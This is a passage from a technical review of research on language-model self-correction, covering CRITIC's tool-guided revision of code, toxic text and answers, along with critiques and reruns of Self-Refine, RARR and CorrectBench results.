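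Later work has varied the training method. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) train a second model to score each new program. They argue that a model can reach correct code from any failed attempt in one step. *MURPHY* (2025) adapts GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, to several rounds of feedback. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains a model to predict its program's output and use the prediction as feedback, so the model again relies on its own judgement when no interpreter is available.

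### Coding agents on real software

Coding agents routinely run programs while they work. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public records of agents fixing reported bugs in open-source projects. They then gave Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.2) 200 such bugs from the SWE-bench collection. They either let the agents run code freely or told them not to run it and left the projects' dependencies uninstalled.

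Claude Code fixed 63% and 64% of the bugs in the two halves of the set without running code, and 64% and 67% when it could run code. Codex fixed 74% and 73% without running code, and 73% and 75% when it could. The average gain from running code was 1.25 points, which is not statistically significant, though a small benefit is still possible. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens when it couldn't run code. In a stricter test that blocked the commands for running tests, it fixed 63 of 100 bugs, compared with 67 when it was free to run them.

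The agents usually found the right file without running anything, and more than half of their fixes took a single edit, so feedback often had little to improve. Between 81% and 100% of the unrestricted agents' failed fixes, depending on the agent and the set of bugs, had passed the checks the agent chose to run. An agent that misunderstands a bug report can easily choose tests based on the same misunderstanding.

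## Reducing toxicity with an automatic scorer

CRITIC's third tool is Perspective API, a free classifier launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a part of Google. It scores a text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. CRITIC uses these scores to make a model's text less toxic.

### From a score to a new continuation

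The model receives the beginning of a passage and continues it. Perspective gives the continuation an overall toxicity score and separate scores for six attributes, including insult, profanity and identity attack. CRITIC puts the highest-scoring attribute and its score into a template, producing a sentence such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". This sentence is the whole critique, whereas in question answering and programming the model writes its own. The model then writes a new continuation. The loop stops when the overall score falls below 10%, or after four rewrites.

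One prompt in the paper's appendix is about people who make a show of not eating meat. The draft called them some of the most hypocritical people the writer had ever met and began to accuse a vegan acquaintance of regular beatings. It scored 0.521 for toxicity and 0.568 for insult. The rewrite, which scored 0.066, says these people eat meat after work when nobody is looking. It drops the open insult but still portrays them as hypocrites.

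CRITIC prompts the model to write a "different" continuation without repeating the old one, but nothing requires the model to keep the draft's meaning. In one of the prompt's three worked examples, the text begins by calling genetically modified organisms humanity's mortal enemy, and the new continuation praises them for creating wonderful food options.

### The test and its two measures

Gou and colleagues drew 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web. They used only prompts labelled as non-toxic. The model wrote 25 continuations for each. If $s(y_{j,k})$ is the toxicity score of continuation $k$ for prompt $j$, and $N$ is the number of prompts, the two measures are

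$$\text{mean maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{k} s(y_{j,k}),$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } \max_k s(y_{j,k}) > 0.5}{N}.$$

Both measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, so they can be high even when toxic text is rare. If every continuation had a 1% chance of scoring above 0.5, about 22% of prompts would have at least one that did.

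The table also gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A low value is a rough sign of fluency. The last column measures diversity as the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

| Model | Mean maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.325 → 0.173 | 0.192 → 0.040 | 14.54 → 15.66 | 0.77 → 0.78 |
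| text-davinci-003 | 0.344 → 0.180 | 0.210 → 0.045 | 13.97 → 14.43 | 0.80 → 0.81 |

With ChatGPT, 192 of the 1,000 prompts led to at least one toxic continuation before correction and 40 did afterwards, which is the 79.2% reduction that the paper highlights. Fluency and diversity hardly changed.

The mean maximum toxicity score fell by only 47%. The two reductions differ because the probability depends only on whether a score crosses 0.5, so a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as much as one from 0.52 to 0.07. The corrected mean of 0.173 is well above the loop's stopping threshold of 0.1, so on some prompts at least one continuation must have gone through all four rewrites without reaching that threshold.

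Rewriting can also raise the toxicity score. One draft described the Darwin Awards, a mock honor for people who die through their own stupidity, and scored 0.339. The first rewrite repeated the draft. The second changed a few words at the end and scored 0.255. Perspective's highest attribute for this version was flirtation, although the text was about a death. The next critique was therefore "32% toxicity of flirtation", and the third rewrite scored 0.629. By the test's standard, the loop had turned a non-toxic draft into a toxic one. CRITIC has a score for every version and could return the lowest-scoring one, but its algorithm keeps only the latest.

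### Comparison with trained methods

Gou and colleagues conclude that CRITIC performs about as well as the best methods that require training. They took those methods' results from earlier work, which used GPT-2, a much smaller and older model than the ones they used with CRITIC.

| Method, applied to GPT-2 | Mean maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.520 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 |
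| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 |
| Self-Correct | 0.171 | 0.026 |

ChatGPT with CRITIC and the specially trained GPT-2 have similar final scores, but ChatGPT started with a lower one. Its toxicity probability was 0.192 without any correction, already lower than GPT-2's with GeDi. CRITIC cut ChatGPT's probability by 79%, while PPO cut GPT-2's by 92% and Self-Correct cut it by 95%. Prompting can therefore bring ChatGPT down to the level of a specially trained GPT-2, but the comparison doesn't show that prompting removes as much toxicity as training.

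PPO and Quark train the model with Perspective's scores as the reward, and Self-Correct trains a separate corrector on pairs of texts chosen with the same scores. Every method that brought the probability below 0.1, including CRITIC, therefore used Perspective's scores to reduce toxicity and was evaluated with them too.

### One scorer as guide and judge

Gou and colleagues argue for an external signal on the grounds that models can't reliably judge their own output. When they had the model score its own text instead of using Perspective, toxicity didn't fall. But in the later paper *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) lowered toxicity by repeatedly telling a 7-billion-parameter model to correct itself. The effect leveled off after about six rounds.

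An outside scorer is a sensible guide for revision, but a poor way to evaluate text that a model has rewritten to satisfy it. The loop continues until Perspective gives a low score, which can mean that the text is harmless or that it is offensive in a way Perspective doesn't detect. Human ratings could distinguish the two, but Gou and colleagues report none for this task. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found the same circularity in some of the field's most influential benchmarks and methods. A model that shares Perspective's errors scores well on Perspective, so the test can't reveal those errors.

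DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on how closely such scores match human judgement. The researchers reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model in several ways and had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from each version. Average human ratings largely fell along with Perspective's scores, so at least part of a reduction like CRITIC's is probably real.

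But after strong detoxification, raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained, so some of ChatGPT's failures on the last 40 prompts may be false alarms. The raters also agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how closely any score could match their ratings.

### Would another attempt do as well?

One of the DeepMind methods closely resembles CRITIC's loop without the critique. The model wrote up to four continuations and stopped as soon as a classifier gave one a toxicity score below 0.01. If none passed, it returned the lowest-scoring one. Welbl and colleagues used a classifier separate from Perspective so that the same tool wouldn't both filter and grade the text.

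On non-toxic prompts, this filter cut the toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.05 (89%), although the model got no feedback on what was wrong with a rejected continuation. The result isn't directly comparable with CRITIC's, because the model was weaker and started from a higher toxicity level. Still, it raises the possibility that much of CRITIC's gain comes from trying again until the score is low enough, and that feedback such as "39% toxicity of insult" adds little. Gou and colleagues didn't run the obvious control, which would be to have ChatGPT write up to five continuations without critiques and keep the one with the lowest score.

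### Harmless text that scores high

In another example from the CRITIC paper, the model continues a report about a man who aimed a pistol at a police officer. In the draft, the man threatens to shoot the officer unless he gets on his knees. Perspective scored this 0.547 for threat, although the text only reports a threat. In the rewrite, the man demands that the officer stop "following him", and the toxicity score drops from 0.427 to 0.015. The change is harmless in this test because the model is inventing the story, but in a real crime report it would replace the central allegation with a false one.

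Welbl and colleagues explain that a toxicity score of 0.7 means the classifier is more certain than at 0.5, not that the text is more offensive. CRITIC's "39% toxicity of insult" is therefore closer to a measure of the classifier's confidence, though it reads like a measure of how insulting the text is.

False alarms affect some groups more than others. In Jigsaw's own early evaluations, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. A corrector that follows these scores would keep rewriting such text until it no longer mentioned the identity or used the dialect.

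The scorer misses offensive text too. Perspective tends to miss hate that depends on background knowledge, and one study found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. CRITIC would leave text unchanged if it scored just below 0.10. Perspective also bases its score on only the first 501 characters, so an insult later in the text wouldn't affect it. This hardly matters for CRITIC's short continuations, but a corrector for longer texts would have to score them in pieces.

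### Rewriting that keeps the message

*DetoxLLM* (2024) addresses a harder version of the task, in which the rewrite must be inoffensive and keep the original meaning. In a test on 200 texts, human raters judged 67.5% of its rewrites non-toxic and faithful to the original, compared with 40.6% for an earlier system, ParaDetox. The researchers separately rated texts that can't be made harmless without changing their meaning, a distinction CRITIC doesn't make.

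*Text Detoxification* (2025) argues that DetoxLLM removes toxicity but retains little of the original meaning. Its own system uses reinforcement learning to reward both low toxicity and similarity in meaning. This resembles RARR's combination of attribution and preservation, and it addresses the weakness in CRITIC's loop, which uses only the toxicity score.

Two projects rewrite training data so that a model learns to produce less toxic text. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) instructs a model to rewrite toxic training text without changing its meaning. While the model writes, the system compares its word probabilities with those of a small toxic model and steers it away from toxic wording, then generates several candidates and ranks them. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), a model rewrites its own toxic output to create contrasting pairs for training. In the largest run, with 20,000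 prompts, 0.01% of the rewritten texts still counted as toxic. As with CRITIC, a low toxicity figure doesn't show how much of the original message survived.

### A scorer that changed and is about to close

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without always announcing it, so the same text could get different scores in different years. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had dropped from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, but the counts give 46%.

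The change also affected published results. UDDIA, a detoxification method only a few months old, had reported a mean maximum toxicity of 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations, they got 23.6%. Scores didn't shift uniformly across methods, so relative to the others, UDDIA now looked more toxic than before and DAPT looked less toxic.

This weakens CRITIC's comparison with the trained methods further. Gou and colleagues collected their model outputs between January and April 2023 but copied the GPT-2 results from earlier papers. Newer versions of Perspective mostly gave lower scores, so rescoring the older methods would probably make them look better. The comparison of ChatGPT before and after correction is much safer because both sets of scores come from the same study.

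Jigsaw announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the experiment with the original tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare new scorers with Perspective, but not to score newly written continuations.

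CRITIC's loop can use another scorer, but the available ones have similar problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it would share some of Perspective's errors and be a poor independent check on text revised using Perspective's scores. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model can change while its name stays the same, as happened with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take their definition of harmful content from a prompt, which makes them easier to adapt but leaves the definition to whoever writes the prompt. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with calibrated scores.

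## How much of the gain comes from the tool

CRITIC gives a model both feedback from a tool and another chance to write its answer. To separate the two effects, Gou and colleagues ran the same loop without the tool on all three tasks. They conclude that outside feedback is crucial for consistent improvement, but their results vary greatly by task.

### The same loop without its tools

CRITIC tested its method without the outside tools. For question answering, it kept the prompt but had the model write the search results itself. For programs, it removed the interpreter's error messages and computed values from the critique. For toxicity, it had the model estimate the scores that Perspective would have supplied.

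The table shows the average change from the first answer. Several averages combine scores that the paper lists separately for each dataset. For toxicity, the figure is the change in the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, so a decrease is an improvement.

| Task and measure | Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (answer F1) | ChatGPT | +2.33 | +7.7 |
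| Questions (answer F1) | text-davinci-003 | −0.03 | +5.6 |
| Questions (answer F1) | LLaMA-2 7B | −0.5 | +7.1 |
| Questions (answer F1) | LLaMA-2 13B | +0.1 | +10.4 |
| Questions (answer F1) | LLaMA-2 70B | −0.7 | +6.3 |
| Programs (% correct) | ChatGPT | +5.5 | +7.0 |
| Programs (% correct) | text-davinci-003 | +5.1 | +7.3 |
| Toxicity (% of prompts) | ChatGPT | +3.1 | −15.2 |
| Toxicity (% of prompts) | text-davinci-003 | +1.7 | −16.5 |

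In question answering, the search engine accounts for about 70% of ChatGPT's gain and nearly all of the other four models' gains. The comparison is slightly unfair to the tool-free version, because a model that invents its own search results can invent support for its mistake. A prompt designed for checking answers from memory might do better.

In programming, most of the average gain remains without the interpreter, which is plausible because few of the wrong programs had produced an error message. The results vary by dataset, though. On GSM8K, text-davinci-003 lost 1.8 points without the interpreter and gained 2.1 with it. On SVAMP, it lost 3.3 points either way. On TabMWP, it gained 20.3 points without any feedback, possibly because the correction prompt explains the task better than the first prompt does, but Gou and colleagues didn't test this.

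In toxicity reduction, revising without the tool raised the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 19.2% to 22.3% for ChatGPT and made the text less fluent. But Perspective, the tool left out of this loop, also graded the results, so ChatGPT had to predict how a different classifier would score the text. The test shows that ChatGPT predicts Perspective's scores badly, not that it fails to recognize offensive language.

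### Can a model tell which of its answers are wrong?

Gou and colleagues attribute the weak results without tools to models' inability to judge their own answers. They tested this with ChatGPT's chain-of-thought answers to the same 500 questions from each dataset. After searching and writing a critique, the model rated each answer as absolutely correct (A), probably correct (B), probably wrong (C) or absolutely wrong (D). The researchers took the probability $p$ that the model assigned to each rating and combined them into one score:

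$$\text{confidence} = \frac{4p_A + 3p_B + 2p_C + p_D}{4 + 3 + 2 + 1}.$$

If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the confidence is 0.32. The score can only range from 0.1 to 0.4, so it isn't the probability that the answer is right. That doesn't matter here, because the test depends only on how the scores rank the answers.

The measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

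$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Suppose two right answers score 0.38 and 0.30, and two wrong ones score 0.33 and 0.20. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The table compares CRITIC with methods that use no search. Three of them calculate confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. In voting, the model answers 20 more times, and the confidence is the share of these answers that match the original. In plain self-evaluation, the model decides whether its answer is true or false, and the confidence is the probability it assigns to "true".

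| Source of the confidence score | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.731 |
| Average over its tokens | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.693 |
| Its least probable token | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Voting | 0.760 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Plain self-evaluation | 0.668 | 0.731 | 0.713 |
| CRITIC with search | 0.810 | 0.818 | 0.831 |

Voting ties with CRITIC on HotpotQA, although Gou and colleagues write that CRITIC outperforms all the earlier methods. Every method does much better than chance at ranking answers, so their conclusion that models don't know what they know is too strong.

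However, a correction loop must decide whether each answer is right, not just rank the answers. On HotpotQA, plain self-evaluation made this decision correctly 54.0% of the time, less than the 59.1% it would have scored by calling every answer wrong. CRITIC was correct 76.5% of the time. On TriviaQA, CRITIC was correct 88.2% of the time, only slightly above the 86.4% for accepting every answer.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of searching. CRITIC writes a critique and then chooses from four ratings, while plain self-evaluation chooses from two without a critique. The experiment lacks a control that uses the same critique and four-option scale without a search engine.

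Voting also has a weakness that these scores don't measure. Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that agreement among samples from one model is not independent evidence. A model that has learned a false date may repeat it 20 times, whereas a search might find the right one.

### When only wrong answers go back for correction

In the oracle setting, CRITIC uses the answer key to skip answers that are already correct, so it can't make them wrong. A corrector that lowers accuracy in ordinary use can therefore appear to raise it. On SVAMP, for example, text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points in ordinary use but gained 7.0 in the oracle setting.

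On GSM8K, leaving alone the correct programs that CRITIC broke would have raised ChatGPT's gain from about 5.8 points to 8.9, but the gain in the oracle setting, which uses the answer key, was 11.4. The remaining 2.5 points probably come from stopping the loop once the answer is right. Without the key, the loop can reach the right answer in one round and replace it with a wrong one in the next.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how the answer key affects correction without tools. The model reviewed its answer, wrote feedback and answered again, for up to two rounds. The paper used GSM8K, HotpotQA and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

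| Model | Test | First answer | Corrected with the key | Corrected without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score that improved with the answer key fell below its starting point without it. Guessing could explain most of GPT-3.5's gain with the key on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so a guesser who learns that one is wrong has a one-in-four chance on the next try and, if that fails, a one-in-three chance on the try after. Two tries would fix half of the wrong answers and raise the score from 75.8 to 87.9, close to the 89.7 that GPT-3.5 achieved.

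The sharpest contrast in the CRITIC paper involves Self-Refine, a method in which one model writes a draft, gives itself feedback and revises. Gou and colleagues quote results for Codex, an OpenAI model for code, on GSM8K. Its accuracy was 71.3% at first, 26.7% after Self-Refine, and 76.2% after Self-Refine with the oracle, which uses the answer key to keep right answers from being changed. On these figures, Self-Refine without the oracle turned most of the right answers into wrong ones.

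*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports almost no change on the same problems for three other models without the oracle, so that collapse isn't typical. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. With the oracle, they reached 68.9%, 76.2% and 93.8%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so it had little opportunity to correct or introduce errors.

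### A fair first answer

Self-Refine did much better on other tasks. Its average gain across all seven tasks that Madaan and colleagues tried was about 20 points. One of the largest gains was in writing text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts, where ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0%.

Self-Refine's original gain came largely from explaining the task more clearly. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use every concept, while the feedback step pointed out the missing ones. When they added the instruction to the first prompt, a newer version of the model covered 81.8% of the concepts in a single attempt. Applying Self-Refine's correction steps to these better drafts lowered the figure to 75.1%.

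In dialogue, judges preferred GPT-4's revised reply about three times as often as its first one. Madaan and colleagues list this as a score rising from 25.4 to 74.6, but the two numbers are the percentages of judgments that favored each reply. The result is still good evidence that a model can improve its style without a tool, and specific feedback seems to help. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

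In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that a study can show that correction improves a model's best answer only if the first attempt had access to the same resources. Using an interpreter only for correction is still fair, because it can't easily help before there is a program to run, but RARR's use of a search engine is not, because the search engine could have helped to write the original passage.

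RARR's tests don't provide a fair comparison between retrieving evidence before writing and checking the text afterwards. This matters to someone choosing between the two methods, but someone who already has a finished text only needs to know how much revision improves it.

CRITIC's main question-answering results have the same problem, since the model wrote its first answers from memory. Gou and colleagues also tested ReAct, which searches before answering and so allows a fairer comparison. Most of CRITIC's gain remains when it is compared with the better of the memory and ReAct answers on each dataset. The average gain falls from 7.7 points to 5.1 for ChatGPT and from 5.6 to 4.1 for text-davinci-003.

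Correcting ReAct's answers gave mixed results. On HotpotQA, ChatGPT's score went from 50.2 to 50.0, so a second round of searching didn't help. On TriviaQA, it rose from 69.8 to 81.8, but ChatGPT already scored 79.2 without searching, so much of the gain only recovered what had been lost by using ReAct.

According to Kamoi and colleagues, toxicity studies often have a similar weakness because the first prompt doesn't ask for harmless text, although that request would be easy to add. For CRITIC, a fair control would be to tell ChatGPT from the start to continue the passage without offensive language.

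### Critique or another sample?

Gou and colleagues compared CRITIC's oracle version with best-of-N sampling to find out whether critiques do more than give the model another attempt. In best-of-N, the model wrote several new answers from scratch and the best was picked using the answer key. Both methods used the key, but only CRITIC could search. Each cell shows the percentage of exact matches for CRITIC, then for best-of-N.

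| Model | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 59.8 / 53.6 | 77.0 / 72.4 | 43.1 / 40.3 |
| ChatGPT | 69.6 / 60.9 | 80.9 / 82.0 | 44.3 / 42.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52.3 / 46.7 | 57.5 / 56.6 | 28.6 / 30.2 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 57.5 / 48.7 | 59.5 / 75.0 | 32.5 / 36.3 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 71.0 / 63.5 | 74.0 / 76.0 | 39.5 / 44.2 |

CRITIC beat best-of-N by an average of 4.5 points with text-davinci-003 and 3.3 with ChatGPT. The paper's main text cites these averages as proof that critiques guide the model to better answers. The LLaMA-2 results, in an appendix, are much less favorable. CRITIC lost to best-of-N on HotpotQA at all three model sizes and on TriviaQA at two.

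CRITIC's largest loss to Best-of-N, 59.5 to 75.0 with the 13B model on TriviaQA, may be an anomaly. Best-of-N scored 56.6 with the 7B model and 76.0 with the 70B model, so 75.0 is surprisingly high for the 13B model. Even without that result, CRITIC's advantage is consistent only on AmbigNQ. On the other two datasets, the LLaMA-2 models could often produce the right answer from memory if they had several tries and a way to select it.

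When no oracle is available to pick the best answer, voting is the practical substitute, though it is less reliable. Huang and colleagues compared voting with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticize one another's answers. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% after two rounds of debate, which took nine responses. Voting over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Debate beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but comparing it only with that figure would have credited the criticism with a gain that voting achieves with less computation.

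### The case against correction without tools

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that could find its own mistakes wouldn't give the right answer in the first place. They argue that a well-trained model's first response is already close to its best for the prompt, and that asking for feedback can lead it to a worse one. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that Terry spends $75 on yogurt in 30 days. When told to review the answer and "find problems", it reported a mistake it hadn't made.

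That instruction assumes the answer is wrong, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral ones. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on GSM8K went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. For the strongest models, then, their experiments show a lack of benefit more clearly than they show harm. Llama-2 70B fell from 62.0% to 41.5% with the same instruction.

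Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a survey of work up to May 2024. They found no convincing case in which a prompted model improved its best answers on general tasks through its own feedback. Correction did work when models had reliable tools or had been trained on large amounts of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples. Models could usually revise well when given good feedback, so the main difficulty was producing that feedback.

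The survey allows for exceptions where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is simpler than producing the whole list. Similarly, if the task is to combine four numbers to make 24, simple arithmetic confirms the answer.

A model may miss its own mistakes when it checks them because they aren't random. It wrote them because it assigned them a high probability, and it is likely to do so again. This is consistent with the result by Kalai and colleagues that generating valid statements is harder than judging them, since their result concerns a mixture of valid statements and random errors.

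### Evidence that refinement can help

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that extra attempts are always a better use of computation than self-criticism, and combines the two. A model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, then takes each through four rounds of continuing the reasoning, criticizing it and correcting it. A vote over the eight final answers decides the result, with no tool or answer key.

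They tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of problems. Compared with voting over eight unrefined solutions, the method raised average accuracy by 4.5 to 12.5 points, depending on the model. The table breaks down the gain for two of the models. The middle column shows the results when the model rewrote its solutions without writing a critique first.

| Model and test | Voting only | Rewriting without critique | Rewriting with critique |
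|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 29.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 12.5 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 39.5 | 44.9 | 47.2 |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting. For the small model on MATH500, the critique added only 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained. The rest may include repairs that need no mathematical insight, such as finishing a solution that stopped before giving an answer.

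Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also favors refinement, because it matches the number of initial solutions and not the total computation. Refinement generates 12 more texts for each solution, or 104 texts per problem, while voting generates 8. They argue that more samples would add little, since on one competition the average number of distinct lines of reasoning grew only from about 1.2 with 2 samples to 2.5 with 32. But settling the matter would require testing voting with the same total computation, and they don't report that result.

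Individual corrections were often unhelpful. For some models and rounds, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse, and the method relies on the final vote to limit the damage. The paper's showcase example shows how unreliable a critique can be. In a problem about a triangle ABC with AB equal to BC, the model had the right answer, 28°, from the start. In the second round, its critique introduced a right angle that the problem doesn't mention, and the model rebuilt its argument.

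The new argument contains an error, although Bilal and colleagues call it the first valid one. It takes the angles at B and C to be equal, but because sides AB and BC are equal, the equal angles are those at A and C, as in the first version. The answer stayed at 28° only because both versions subtract 124 from 180 and halve the result.

Training models to correct themselves is more promising than prompting them to do so. Bilal and colleagues describe SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning over several turns to improve self-correction, and ReVISE, which trains a model to decide whether to stop or refine its answer. In an update to their survey, Kamoi and colleagues add OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that learned through reinforcement learning to recognize mistakes and change its approach while reasoning. None of the models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 had this kind of training, so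 their negative results may not apply to models that do.

Training of this kind should help most where the model can work out the answer from what it already has, as in mathematics. A model can't learn from it who took over Hertfordshire's fire service after the training data ended, so correcting answers to such questions still requires a search.

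## How the gains hold up on newer models, other tasks and long reports

The original RARR and CRITIC results come from models released in 2022 and 2023. In October 2025, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* introduced the CorrectBench benchmark and reran both methods on nine models, most of them from 2024. Other recent studies deal with reports many pages long, which RARR was not designed for.

### RARR on nine models

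CorrectBench covers 11 correction methods and seven datasets: HotpotQA, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, HumanEval, AQuA (algebra word problems), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer by searching). The researchers drew about 100 questions from each dataset and removed a few outliers.

The table shows the average change in accuracy across the nine models. The fourth column, calculated from the paper's appendix, leaves out QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Self-Refine, which uses no tools, has no HumanEval average.

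| Dataset | Baseline | RARR | RARR without QwQ-32B | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8 | +4.7 | +2.1 | +4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| GPQA | 18.6 | +18.3 | +17.9 | +22.1 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | +2.5 | −0.1 | +5.3 |
| AQuA | 61.2 | +5.6 | +3.8 | +8.2 |
| MATH | 75.1 | +7.7 | +7.5 | +6.7 |
| HumanEval | 72.7 | +4.6 | +3.3 | – |

RARR raised the average on all seven datasets, but much of the gain on several of them came from one model, QwQ-32B. Its baseline was only 63.4% on GSM8K and 19.9% on HumanEval, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.6% and 73.4%. Scores this low from a reasoning model suggest that many of its answers broke off early or came in the wrong format, which any second attempt could fix. On GSM8K, six of the nine models did worse with RARR, and the average gain disappears without QwQ-32B.

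The large gain on GPQA is also doubtful. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, yet the average baseline was 18.6% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 7.5%. Either the models didn't see the options or the scoring rejected many answers because of their format. Self-Refine, which doesn't search, gained more than RARR on these questions, so search probably wasn't the main reason for RARR's gain.

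Self-Refine matched or beat RARR on five of the six datasets where both have averages. However, CorrectBench's Self-Refine prompt contains nine solved problems, while the baseline prompt contains none, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-criticism. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that models rarely improve their reasoning without outside feedback. In the only Self-Refine example the paper prints, the model is asked about the degree of a polynomial but corrects a program that counts cars in a parking lot.

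The samples are also small. At 80% accuracy on 100 questions, a single model's score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The paper doesn't make clear how many questions it used. It lists scores such as 9.74%, which a single run on 100 or fewer questions can't produce, so the scores must be averages of several runs or come from more questions.

### What CorrectBench ran as RARR

RARR revises a finished text, so CorrectBench first has the model write a paragraph that answers the question, whereas the baseline prompts it directly for a final answer in a fixed format. RARR's gain therefore includes the effect of writing a paragraph first, and on mathematics that effect may account for most of the gain. Gao and colleagues found that their edit model couldn't redo a mathematical argument, and few web pages contain the answer to a particular word problem.

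The paper's one worked example of RARR shows no revision. The model correctly calculates that a robe takes three bolts of fiber. The field for the revised text contains only "Default revision text", and the final answer matches the draft.

The token and call counts raise the same doubt. On 150 MATH problems, RARR used an average of 533 tokens and two calls, while a direct answer used 791 tokens. The original pipeline samples questions three times and then judges each snippet, so either the counts are incomplete or many of the steps didn't run.

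The baseline isn't clearly defined either. Its listed prompts include instructions to find problems in the previous answer and improve it, identical to those used by RCI, one of the correction methods. If the researchers used these instructions, the baseline answers had already been through a correction step. Prompts can also change the scores a lot without any correction, as when chain-of-thought prompting lowered the HumanEval average by 12.6 points.

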